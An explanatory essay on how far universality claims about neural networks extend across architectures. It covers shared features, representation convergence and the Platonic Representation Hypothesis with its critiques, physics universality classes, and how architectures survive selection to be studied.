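# Which Neural Network Architectures Do Universality Claims Cover?

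## What a universality claim says, and the kinds of network it is made about

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on example data. The architecture is everything engineers fix beforehand, including the number of layers, the operation each performs, and how they connect. A universality claim is a statement that trained networks with different weights, and often different architectures, come to share some trait. The trait may be a feature, which is a property of the input that some part of the network's internal activity tracks. For example, a feature might be that a passage is in Arabic. The trait may also be a circuit, which is a set of features and the weights that connect them, or something much coarser, such as the rate at which errors fall as networks grow.

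*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2023), compared features from two small language models, which predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text. The models had the same architecture and training text but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights, among other things. For each feature in one model, the team found the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it best over the same text. The median of these best correlations was 0.72, and a feature for Arabic script reached 0.91. Single neurons matched less well, at 0.46. Bricken and colleagues called this the "most minimal version of universality one could hope for", but they suspected a deeper kind because other groups had reported very similar features in other models.

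Later claims are broader. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) fitted a single dictionary of features to four language models of about a billion weights each, all from different developers (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries for each model. Part of the agreement comes from the method, because the training objective rewards a dictionary in which one model's features can reconstruct another model's activity. Ognev and colleagues accept that some of their measurements may reflect this. They limit their conclusion to the models they evaluated, but their subtitle, "One Feature Dictionary Across Language Models", is easily read more broadly.

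All four of those models are transformers, the design behind nearly every large language model. So "across language models" could mean these four, all transformers, or any network that could learn to predict text, including designs that nobody has built at scale. The set of networks a claim is about is its population, which authors often state loosely or not at all. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), for instance, the universality hypothesis covers distinct networks "trained on comparable data distributions", which restricts the data but not the architecture.

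### Three things the word can mean

The claim about features and circuits grew out of work on image recognition. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers paired each unit in one network with the unit in another that correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had a near-perfect match and others had no close match. Agreement was weakest in the fourth layer. Groups of units in different networks often covered the same small subspace of possible activity patterns, but the individual units divided that subspace up differently. The networks shared only part of what they had learned, although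 they had the same architecture and training data and nearly the same accuracy.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, generalized this into the hypothesis that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, which respond to a curved edge at one orientation, and units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They called this evidence "anecdotal" and the hypothesis speculative. All four networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image, so the sample covered different architectures from only one family.

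Olah and colleagues also set a stricter standard than correlation. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would fire on many of the same pictures without being the same feature, so Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise a feature in several models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours. Bricken and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing two models. One pair of features, which both fired on the abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, had activations that correlated at 0.98, but the weights through which they influence the next token correlated negatively. The weights disagreed mostly on tokens that neither model was likely to predict, and a measure closer to the features' real effect on predictions agreed well with the activation correlations. Still, researchers need to define "the same feature" before they can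 count how often it recurs.

Other researchers compare whole representations. A representation is the activity of an entire layer, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Feed the same inputs to two networks, record for each network how close every pair of inputs lies,

$$K_{ij} = h(x_i)\cdot h(x_j),$$

and compare the two tables. (Here $h(x_i)$ is the activity that input $x_i$ produces.) If the whole space rotates, every neuron's activity changes and the table stays the same. Two networks can therefore agree on the geometry while no neuron in one matches any neuron in the other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different models converge as the models improve, is a claim of this sort.

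Physicists use the word differently again. For them universality means that behaviour at large scale does not depend on fine detail. A fluid near its critical point and certain magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism obey the same power laws with the same exponents, although their atoms have little in common. The renormalisation group, a mathematical technique for describing a system from further and further away, explains why: most details wash out and a few aggregate quantities survive. For neural networks the corresponding trait would be something like the exponent $\alpha$ in

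$$L \propto N^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the loss (the error that training reduces) and $N$ the number of weights. Two architectures could share $\alpha$ and have no feature in common.

In the physical sense of universality, unlike the others, part of the claim is which systems it covers. Physicists sort systems into universality classes by general properties such as the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the system. A difference in exponents between systems from two classes therefore doesn't refute the claim.

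The universal approximation theorem is about something else, despite its name. It states that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer and a suitable nonlinear operation can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem concerns which functions some choice of weights could express. It does not determine which weights training finds, and two networks that both meet its conditions may be entirely different inside.

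### The designs

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector $h$, and passes it through a stack of blocks. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write it, block number $l$ computes

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}.$$

The term $a^l$ is the output of attention, which gathers information from the current token and the earlier ones, weighting each by how well it matches a query computed from the current token. The term $f^l$ is the output of a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately.

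The block keeps $h^{l-1}$ and adds to it. An arrangement of this form, $y = x + F(x)$, is a residual or skip connection: the layer $F$ contributes a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Over $L$ blocks the corrections add up,

$$h^{L} = h^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^{l} + f^{l}),$$

and the running total is the residual stream. Because every layer takes its input from this total and adds its output to it, the feed-forward layer in block 2 can affect the one in block 5 directly, without the blocks between them having to relay anything. Much interpretability work on transformers relies on that property.

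Rai and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations. In practice a transformer rescales the vector before (in older designs, after) each attention and feed-forward step, commonly by

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)},$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root-mean-square size of the entries of $h$, $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each entry, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This keeps deep stacks trainable. It also means that the next step receives the direction of the vector and almost nothing about its length.

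Recurrent networks handle text in another way. They go through the sequence one token at a time and carry a state of fixed size, so they have to compress the past, where a transformer can look back at each earlier token. The gated kinds learn how much of the state to overwrite. In the gated recurrent unit, or GRU,

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t .$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after token $t$, $\tilde h_t$ is a proposed new state, and the gate $z_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the previous and proposed states. The older LSTM (long short-term memory) uses more gates and a separate memory vector for the same purpose. The gate depends on the previous state through a nonlinear function, so a computer has to process the sequence in order, which makes training on long texts slow.

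Linear recurrent layers, among them the state-space models, remove that obstacle by making the update linear in the state:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t .$$

Substituting the equation into itself gives $h_t = \sum_{k \le t} A^{t-k} B x_k$ when the initial state is zero. The sum has no nonlinear steps between its terms, and hardware can evaluate it for all positions in parallel. Mamba, the best-known member of the family, lets the coefficients vary with the input while keeping the update linear in the state. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) describes the whole Mamba block, in which a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens, the state carries information over longer distances, and a multiplicative gate filters the result. The block then adds that result to its input, so Mamba has a residual stream, as a transformer does.

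In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward layer gives way to many parallel ones, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}\text{-}k} p_i(h)\, E_i(h).$$

$E_i$ is the $i$-th expert, and $p_i(h)$ is the weight the router gives it. $k$ is usually far smaller than the number of experts, so the model can hold many more parameters than it uses on any one token. The attention layers and the residual stream usually stay the same.

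### Two instruments for looking inside

Neurons are poor units for comparing networks. Rai and colleagues report that Gurnee and others found only 1–5% of neurons recurring across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Comparing neurons between architectures is even harder because, as Wang and colleagues point out, Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the neurons of a transformer's feed-forward layer. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things.

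The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way round this. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the recorded activity $x$ of the model under study, and it rewrites that activity as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat x$ towards $x$ and penalises large values of $f_i$, so that only a few features are active on any token. Some versions keep only the $k$ largest values instead of using a penalty. The dictionary is usually much bigger than the layer. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. An SAE needs only a list of activation vectors, which every architecture produces.

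SAEs have weaknesses as a way to compare models. Ognev and colleagues note that separately trained SAEs disagree on most of their features even when only the seed changes, so a mismatch between two models may come from the SAEs. The method also assumes that activity is a sparse sum of directions, and it will return such a sum for any network, whether or not the network is organised that way.

A probe is simpler. The researcher chooses a property in advance, collects examples with and without it, records the network's activity on each, and fits a classifier such as

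$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Rai and colleagues describe a study that tested for about a hundred properties in seven language models, one of them whether the text is French, and that allowed the classifier to use only a handful of neurons so as to locate where the property sits. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read off. Whether the network makes any use of it is a separate matter, which takes an intervention to settle.

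### What depends on the population

Interpretability researchers have studied toy models and small transformers in detail. If their findings carry over to other models, researchers won't have to start again with each new release. If not, each model and task will need a large independent effort, according to Rai and colleagues. Olah and colleagues described two extremes for vision. At one extreme, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in every model. At the other, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Wang and colleagues expect universality across architectures to fall between these extremes.

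The same problem affects safety methods. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a good feature dictionary to monitor a network for a particular feature and to change its behaviour by altering feature values. Such a monitor can carry over to the next model only if that model has the feature and stores it in a similar form. The SharedSAE method also depends on each model having a residual stream, because it takes its data from there. For a future design without one, the data would have to come from somewhere else in the network.

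Universality matters to theorists because it bears on whether one theory could cover different networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and they offer universal phenomena as one of five lines of evidence. They separate three kinds. The first is universality of inductive bias (a design's leaning towards some solutions over others), which appears when different architectures do about equally well. Convolutional networks and transformers, for example, reach similar results in vision once compute, data and training recipe match, and different designs of image generator can produce nearly the same picture from the same noise. The second is universality in data, which means that datasets from different domains share statistical structure. Images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies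 follow Zipf's law in many languages. Simon and colleagues hold that deep learning must depend on some such shared structure, because no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. The third is universality in representations. They find that representations are similar across random seeds, widths, architectures, training objectives and even between vision and language, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and better.

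Simon and colleagues compare all this to renormalisation in physics and convergent evolution in biology. They argue that if the mechanisms inside large models are universal, those mechanisms should depend mainly on what all the models have in common, and a simple description should exist. The inference is reasonable, but the models could have the residual stream or normalisation in common rather than the data. A theory based on those features would describe the networks people happen to build.

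They write that the range of settings in which representations converge is not fully known, and they cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. They also leave open what the universality classes for representations are. Physicists have such classes for the systems they study, but neural network researchers do not yet have them. They expect their theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of the others.

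In their introduction, they observe that universal phenomena have appeared more and more "as applied deep learning has scaled up and converged on best practices". This convergence narrows the range of networks that people train at scale, which can raise the measured agreement even if the networks left out would have disagreed.

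## Five populations that "all networks" can mean

Researchers have examined the insides of only a tiny fraction of the networks that a universality claim might cover. At its widest, such a claim covers all writable networks, meaning every network that someone could write down, with any arrangement of layers and any weights. Trainable networks are the writable networks that training can bring to a useful loss. Published architectures are the designs that researchers have described in papers. Architectures in use are the few that companies and laboratories have trained at scale and still run. Examined checkpoints are saved sets of trained weights that their developers released and that somebody then opened up and studied.

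These populations nest only roughly. Some published architectures have never trained well, and some exist only in proofs. Companies keep some designs secret, so an architecture can be in use without appearing in any paper. Interpretability researchers often study toy models that nobody would deploy. The unit of counting also changes from an architecture, which can yield any number of trained networks, to a checkpoint, which is one network from one training run. A finding about a checkpoint is evidence about its architecture only if other runs would have given the same result. The four image networks that Li and colleagues compared differed only in their starting weights, yet they had only some of their units in common.

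"Trainable" also depends on effort and hardware. A design that fails after a month of tuning may succeed after a year, or on a chip that suits its operations better, so the word means little without a stated tuning time and type of hardware.

Designs that nobody has built yet belong to the writable population, and those that will turn out to work also belong to the trainable one, but none belong to the other three. Readers usually want to apply universality claims to these unbuilt designs, for instance to reuse a safety monitor on next year's model, but the evidence comes from examined checkpoints.

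### One claim in each population

Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in both of their small language models. The claim that all networks have this feature is false for writable networks. This can be shown without an experiment, because a network with every weight set to zero gives the same output whatever the text.

For trainable networks an argument gets part of the way. Suppose the training text contains some Arabic, and let $L_{\text{blind}}$ be the lowest loss that any predictor can reach while ignoring whether the preceding text is in Arabic script. Any network with a loss below $L_{\text{blind}}$ must be using the script, whatever its architecture. How demanding this is depends on the gap between $L_{\text{blind}}$ and the best achievable loss $L^{*}$, which is roughly

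$$L_{\text{blind}} - L^{*} \approx q\,\Delta ,$$

where $q$ is the share of tokens that are Arabic and $\Delta$ is the average extra loss on those tokens from ignoring the script. If one token in a thousand is Arabic and ignorance costs 5 units of loss on each, the gap is 0.005. A network could easily miss the best loss by more than that and still be useful, so "useful" doesn't guarantee that the network has learned anything about Arabic. The argument also shows only that the information affects the predictions. The network might spread it over many directions of activity, with no single feature that a sparse autoencoder would pick out.

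To test the claim on published architectures, someone would have to train each of them on the same text. Many were designed for images or other data, and some would need heavy adaptation first. The claim is probably true for architectures in use, because developers train large language models on text in many languages, but the evidence comes from a few families, mostly transformers. Bricken and colleagues observed it directly in the two checkpoints they examined.

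There are no observations of designs nobody has built. The argument about $L_{\text{blind}}$ still applies to them, because it makes no reference to architecture. Extending the finding that the information sits in one tidy feature would require some further reason to think that the design makes no difference.

### All, conditional, and no quantifier

Authors also differ in how much of a population their claims cover. A "for all" claim is the strictest, and a single counterexample refutes it. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, attribute to Olah and colleagues the claim that all networks trained for a given task are highly similar, and they consider it unlikely to hold strictly. However, Olah and colleagues wrote only that analogous features and circuits "form across models and tasks", without saying "all".

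Linguists and philosophers call a sentence like that a generic. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although no male duck does. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has pointed out that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes carry it. A generic can be true despite exceptions, and no particular share of cases makes it true. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, tested how people judge generics about invented animals. Participants often accepted a generic when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the property, but when they read the same generic without figures, they took it to mean that nearly all the animals had it. If readers of machine-learning papers behave similarly, an author can write "networks learn X" after testing a few models and leave readers believing that almost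 every network does.

A conditional claim has the form "all networks that meet condition $C$ have trait $X$". Jones and others made one in 2022, claiming that adversarially robust networks trained for the same task learn similar representations whatever their architecture, starting weights or training settings. An adversarially robust network resists small changes to an image that are chosen to cause a mistake. Klabunde and colleagues tested the claim by comparing pairs of image classifiers with equal robustness training on three datasets, using four measures of similarity. On ImageNet1k, the dataset behind the original claim, all four measures rose with robustness. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, with ordinary images as input, only the measure based on nearest neighbours correlated significantly with robustness. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness rose.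 Most of that disagreement arose in the last layer, and retraining that layer alone brought the predictions closer together.

So the condition was incomplete, because the dataset mattered as well. This kind of failure is useful because researchers can learn from it what to add to the condition. But an architecture that never meets the condition cannot be a counterexample, so a conditional universality claim can look well confirmed when few kinds of network have met its condition.

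### Why "most" needs a weighting

"Most networks have trait $X$" sounds like a modest compromise between "all" and a generic. To give it a truth value, one has to assign a weight $\mu$ to each architecture $a$ and compute

$$\text{share with } X = \frac{\mu(\{a : a \text{ has } X\})}{\mu(\{\text{all } a\})} .$$

There are infinitely many writable architectures, because one can always add another layer. They cannot all get the same weight, because the total would be infinite if that weight were positive and zero if it were zero. One could instead halve an architecture's weight for every extra symbol in its description, so that simpler designs count for more. But the length of a description depends on the language. In a programming library where attention is a single command, transformers have short descriptions and so get more weight. A library built around recurrence would favour recurrent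 networks.

Finite populations have the same trouble in a milder form. Imagine a field with ten designs, one of which accounts for 900 of the 1,000 released models and 99% of their use. A trait found only in that design occurs in 10% of designs, 90% of models and 99% of use. A trait found in every design except that one occurs in 90% of designs, 10% of models and 1% of use. Each percentage is the right one for some question. A safety regulator may care about use, while a theorist who wants to know what depends on design would count designs. The theorist would still have to decide whether two transformers with different normalisation are one design or two.

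Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability that a particular person will live to eighty depends on whether that person is counted as a smoker, an Italian or a marathon runner, and one person can be all three. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that every informative account of probability faces some version of the problem, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. He proposed treating conditional probability as basic, so that a probability always comes with the class it is relative to. This removes the puzzle about what "the" probability is, but Hájek concedes that it leaves open which class should guide someone's beliefs about a given case.

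The designer of a new network faces this remaining problem. Suppose the design has a recurrent state, keeps a residual stream and trains on ordinary web text. A trait may be nearly universal among networks with a residual stream but rare among recurrent ones. The new design belongs to both classes, so the designer can't tell what to expect by counting the members of either one. It would help to know whether the trait depends on the residual stream or on the recurrence.

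### Claims that state their domain

Physicists avoid much of this difficulty by writing the conditions into the claim. Just below the temperature $T_c$ at which a magnet loses its magnetism, its magnetisation follows

$$M \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta} .$$

For the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, $\beta$ is 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.33 in three. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour follows the same law near the critical point, with the three-dimensional value of $\beta$. If the forces between parts of a magnet weaken slowly enough with distance, $\beta$ becomes 1/2. So the definition of a universality class has to include the range of the forces, along with dimension and symmetry.

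In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a simulated fluid in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide by simple rules. In bulk it flows like a real fluid, though it has almost none of a real fluid's molecular detail. They argue that it explains real flow because we can show by a further argument that both systems belong to one universality class and that their other differences don't matter. The conditions for membership include locality (particles affect only their neighbours), conservation of quantities such as momentum, and enough symmetry. The symmetry condition excludes an earlier model on a square grid, which gives the wrong large-scale flow because the flow depends on its direction relative to the grid.

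Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this account risks becoming the ordinary one that Batterman and Rice had rejected, on which a model explains a system because the two share certain features. For neural networks, the two views recommend much the same work. Lange's would have researchers find the features that agreeing networks share, while Batterman and Rice's would have them show why the remaining differences are irrelevant. Both tasks require networks that differ in the features whose relevance is in question, including some that would fall outside the class.

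Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs* papers define the class of networks they cover, as physicists do for their classes. The first, from 2019, has the phrase "of any architecture" in its subtitle, meaning every network whose computation can be written in a small formal language that combines random matrices, weighted sums and nonlinear functions applied entry by entry. Yang shows that the language can express fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, as well as attention, skip connections and normalisation.

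The theorem concerns networks with random weights, before training. Consider the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, \phi_i(x),$$

where $\phi_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer and the $v_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. For fixed activities, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and the covariance between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ is

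$$K_n(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x') .$$

The hard part is proving that this average settles to a fixed value $K(x,x')$ as the layers grow wider, even when a network reuses the same weights at every step, as recurrent networks do. Yang proves this for everything the language can express. In the limit, all these networks are Gaussian processes, meaning that their outputs are jointly normal for any set of inputs, but $K$ differs between architectures. What "any architecture" shares here is this form of randomness at infinite width. Later papers in the series cover the features that training produces.

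Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, do address learning. They split a network at a hidden layer into an encoding map, from the input to the hidden representation, and a decoding map, from there to the output. They assume that both maps can be arbitrary smooth functions, which removes the architecture's particular equations from the theory. This assumption is a fair approximation for large, complex networks whose design hardly constrains the hidden representation. They found that the theory described aspects of learning in networks with different architectures and activation functions, but that many behaviours still depend quantitatively on architecture. Their condition is about flexibility, so in principle one could check whether future architectures meet it.

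A narrower theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) explicitly covers only deep linear networks, which stack layers without any nonlinear step between them. Two such networks of sufficient width learn matching representations, even if their widths differ. A companion theorem shows that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, destroys the match. Nobody uses deep linear networks for language, and weight decay is routine, so the theorem has little bearing on architectures in use.

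### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known universality claim about whole representations. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". That wording covers neural networks in general, but the argument is that networks recover the same structure behind images and text if they are good enough. The name refers to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and text.

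Their mathematical argument covers an idealised case. The world is a series of discrete events, and each kind of data, such as images or text, records every event without losing information. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, it arrives at a representation $f$ for which

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c ,$$

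where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side measures how much more often the pair occurs together than chance would predict. Since the recordings lose nothing, this quantity is the same for two images as for the two sentences that record the same events. An image network and a text network should therefore end up with the same table of similarities. The derivation leaves architecture aside, provided the network can represent the solution. It does require lossless observation, and Huh and colleagues grant that real captions and photographs don't meet that requirement.

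To test the idea they took 78 vision models with varying architectures, objectives and training data. They grouped the models by how many of 19 varied vision tasks each could solve, and then measured how well the models in each group agreed. For input $i$, let $S_A(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in network $A$. The agreement between networks $A$ and $B$ is the average over inputs of

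$$\frac{1}{k}\,|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)| .$$

The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Echoing Tolstoy, Huh and colleagues write that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." Their claim covers only strong models, and they restrict it further to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system might use shortcuts.

They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models. All the models in this comparison are transformers, and the language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The result is therefore evidence for convergence between kinds of data, and any evidence for convergence between architectures has to come from the 78 vision models.

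Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' biases and collective preferences have shaped which models exist, and that the wish to imitate human reasoning could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also point to the "hardware lottery", the advantage a design gets from suiting the available chips. Either factor could make strong models agree without the influence of a shared reality, and grouping models by competence does not distinguish between these explanations. They also note that the agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak.

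Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance, but it still means that the networks disagree about most neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues found a more serious problem with another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole table of similarities between inputs. Unrelated representations get a positive CKA score that grows with the ratio of the network's width to the number of inputs. Larger models are wider, so their scores rise even if nothing has converged. Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match,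 and a deeper model offers more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times, which destroys any real relation, and recorded the scores that remained. They took a high value $\tau$ from these chance scores as the new zero point and rescaled:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Here $s$ is the observed score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the protocol of Huh and colleagues. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not rise systematically with model size. The neighbour measure's correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, with little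 evidence that they converge on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA in their early work, and chose the neighbour measure partly for that reason.

The correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces the loss of global convergence to one step, the calibration of a maximum over layers, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and kinds of data "already overwhelming", but acknowledges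 that the measures are inconsistent with each other.

Neighbour agreement also depends on the test. The blog essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes experiments by Koepke and others (2026) that counted only the single nearest neighbour. Agreement between image and text models fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 samples to about 0.001 with 15 million. The models still had something in common, since chance agreement with 15 million samples is about one in 15 million. But with few candidates, two models can choose the same neighbour because nothing else is nearby. Agreement between models of the same kind of data stayed stable as the number of samples grew. The essay's examples are a small and a large version of one vision model and two language models of different sizes, pairs that differ much less in design than the word "architecture" suggests.

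Most of these replies ask which trait networks share, whether distances, neighbours or something weaker, and they test mostly the same few families. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) bears more directly on the population. Among language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, and trained networks had 0.612. Because CKA has the inflation problem just described, comparing the two numbers is more informative than either alone. Training made these networks less alike, and much of their similarity was there before they had seen any data. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. If that is right, the result covers networks that have the transformer's parts, and competence alone is the wrong condition for including a network.

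A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), accepts a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which different models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. It objects to the further step of inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence. The modest reading is also more useful for the question of population, because experiments could answer which models and which observations it covers.

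### Whether failed designs matter

A practical reader may find these distinctions fussy. Most networks that could be written down are useless, and many published architectures were abandoned, so it may not seem to matter whether they have the trait. Someone who wants to monitor deployed systems needs findings that hold for those systems, and a counterexample from an abandoned design doesn't affect that work.

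This is a sound reason to choose the architectures in use as the population, but it doesn't support a claim about a larger one. Someone who takes this position should write "the architectures now in use have trait $X$" and accept that the claim doesn't cover designs nobody has built yet. The next successful design may resemble an abandoned one more than it resembles a transformer. For example, recurrent networks lost ground in language modelling and then came back in a new form as state-space models.

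The objection also conflates two kinds of failure. Some designs never learn well with any amount of compute, and a claim limited to competent networks rightly excludes them. Others learn well but are too expensive to train. Gated recurrent networks, for example, are slow to train on long texts. That is a good commercial reason to drop them, but it doesn't affect what such a network would represent once it reached a given loss. A claim about all networks that reach that loss includes it, and a researcher who leaves it out of the sample has tested a narrower claim.

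## How an architecture survives to be studied

Interpretability researchers can only study networks that somebody has trained and kept. Before that, someone has to propose the architecture, try it in a small model, and show that it does about as well as a carefully tuned transformer. It has to run efficiently on existing chips and software, and a laboratory has to pay for a large training run and release the weights. Researchers then need tools to read the network's activity, and they choose which findings to publish. This series of steps is the selection filter, and designs drop out at every stage. The order varies, since an engineer may have chips in mind before proposing a design.

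### Proposals and first trials

Researchers seldom record the designs they considered and rejected, so it is hard to count how many architectures are lost this early. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes an automated version of the process that does keep a record. Its system, Genesys, uses language-model agents to propose new language-model architectures, write the code and train the results. It starts from five published designs: a GPT-style transformer, Mamba-2, RetNet, RWKV, and TTT, which keeps its memory in a small model that continues training as it processes input. For each proposal, Genesys changes part of an existing design with probability 0.75, combines two designs with probability 0.2, and starts from scratch with probability 0.05. About 95% of its proposals therefore descend from designs that had already survived selection by human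 researchers.

A checker then tests the code. The network has to run forwards and backwards, use all its weights, and mask the future, so that the output at one token cannot depend on later tokens. In a short run on a small collection of text, it also needs stable gradients, a converging loss and a reasonable amount of computation. Most of these tests catch ordinary bugs, but the masking test would also make Genesys reject diffusion language models, however well they trained. These models fill in a passage over several rounds, and each position can use the text on both sides of it.

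Cheng and colleagues pretrain the designs that pass, using a standard protocol from the work on Pythia, a family of transformers. A new design therefore has to succeed with settings that suited transformers.

Training settings can decide whether an architecture succeeds in a trial. The original transformer normalised its activity after each attention and feed-forward step, which is called post-norm. It relied on warm-up, a gradual increase of the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) at the start of training. Most later models normalise before each step instead, which is called pre-norm. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, cites a 2020 result by Xiong and others that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start and works even without careful warm-up. Researchers could have rejected the original transformer if they had tested it without warm-up,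 and they may reject a new design because it needs a setting nobody tried.

### What it means to train like a transformer

A trial usually counts as a success when the new network trains roughly as a transformer does, which involves several requirements at once. Gradients have to stay usable at depth. To find out how the loss depends on an early layer, training multiplies together the effects of all the later layers. If each of 60 layers shrank the signal by a tenth, only about 0.2% of it would reach the first layer ($0.9^{60} \approx 0.002$), and the early layers would hardly learn. With a residual connection, the effect of layer $k$ is

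$$\frac{\partial h^{k}}{\partial h^{k-1}} = I + \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h^{k-1}} .$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the signal back unchanged, and the layer's own contribution $F_k$ is added to it. Normalisation helps by keeping the size of each layer's input steady.

Borrowing residual connections and normalisation is easier for an inventor than finding alternatives. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) follow current practice by treating recurrent components as "heads" inside a larger network that resembles a transformer. Each recurrent layer normalises its input and adds its output to the residual stream, and feed-forward layers alternate with the recurrent ones. Modern recurrent networks therefore often have a residual stream and normalisation when they are first tested.

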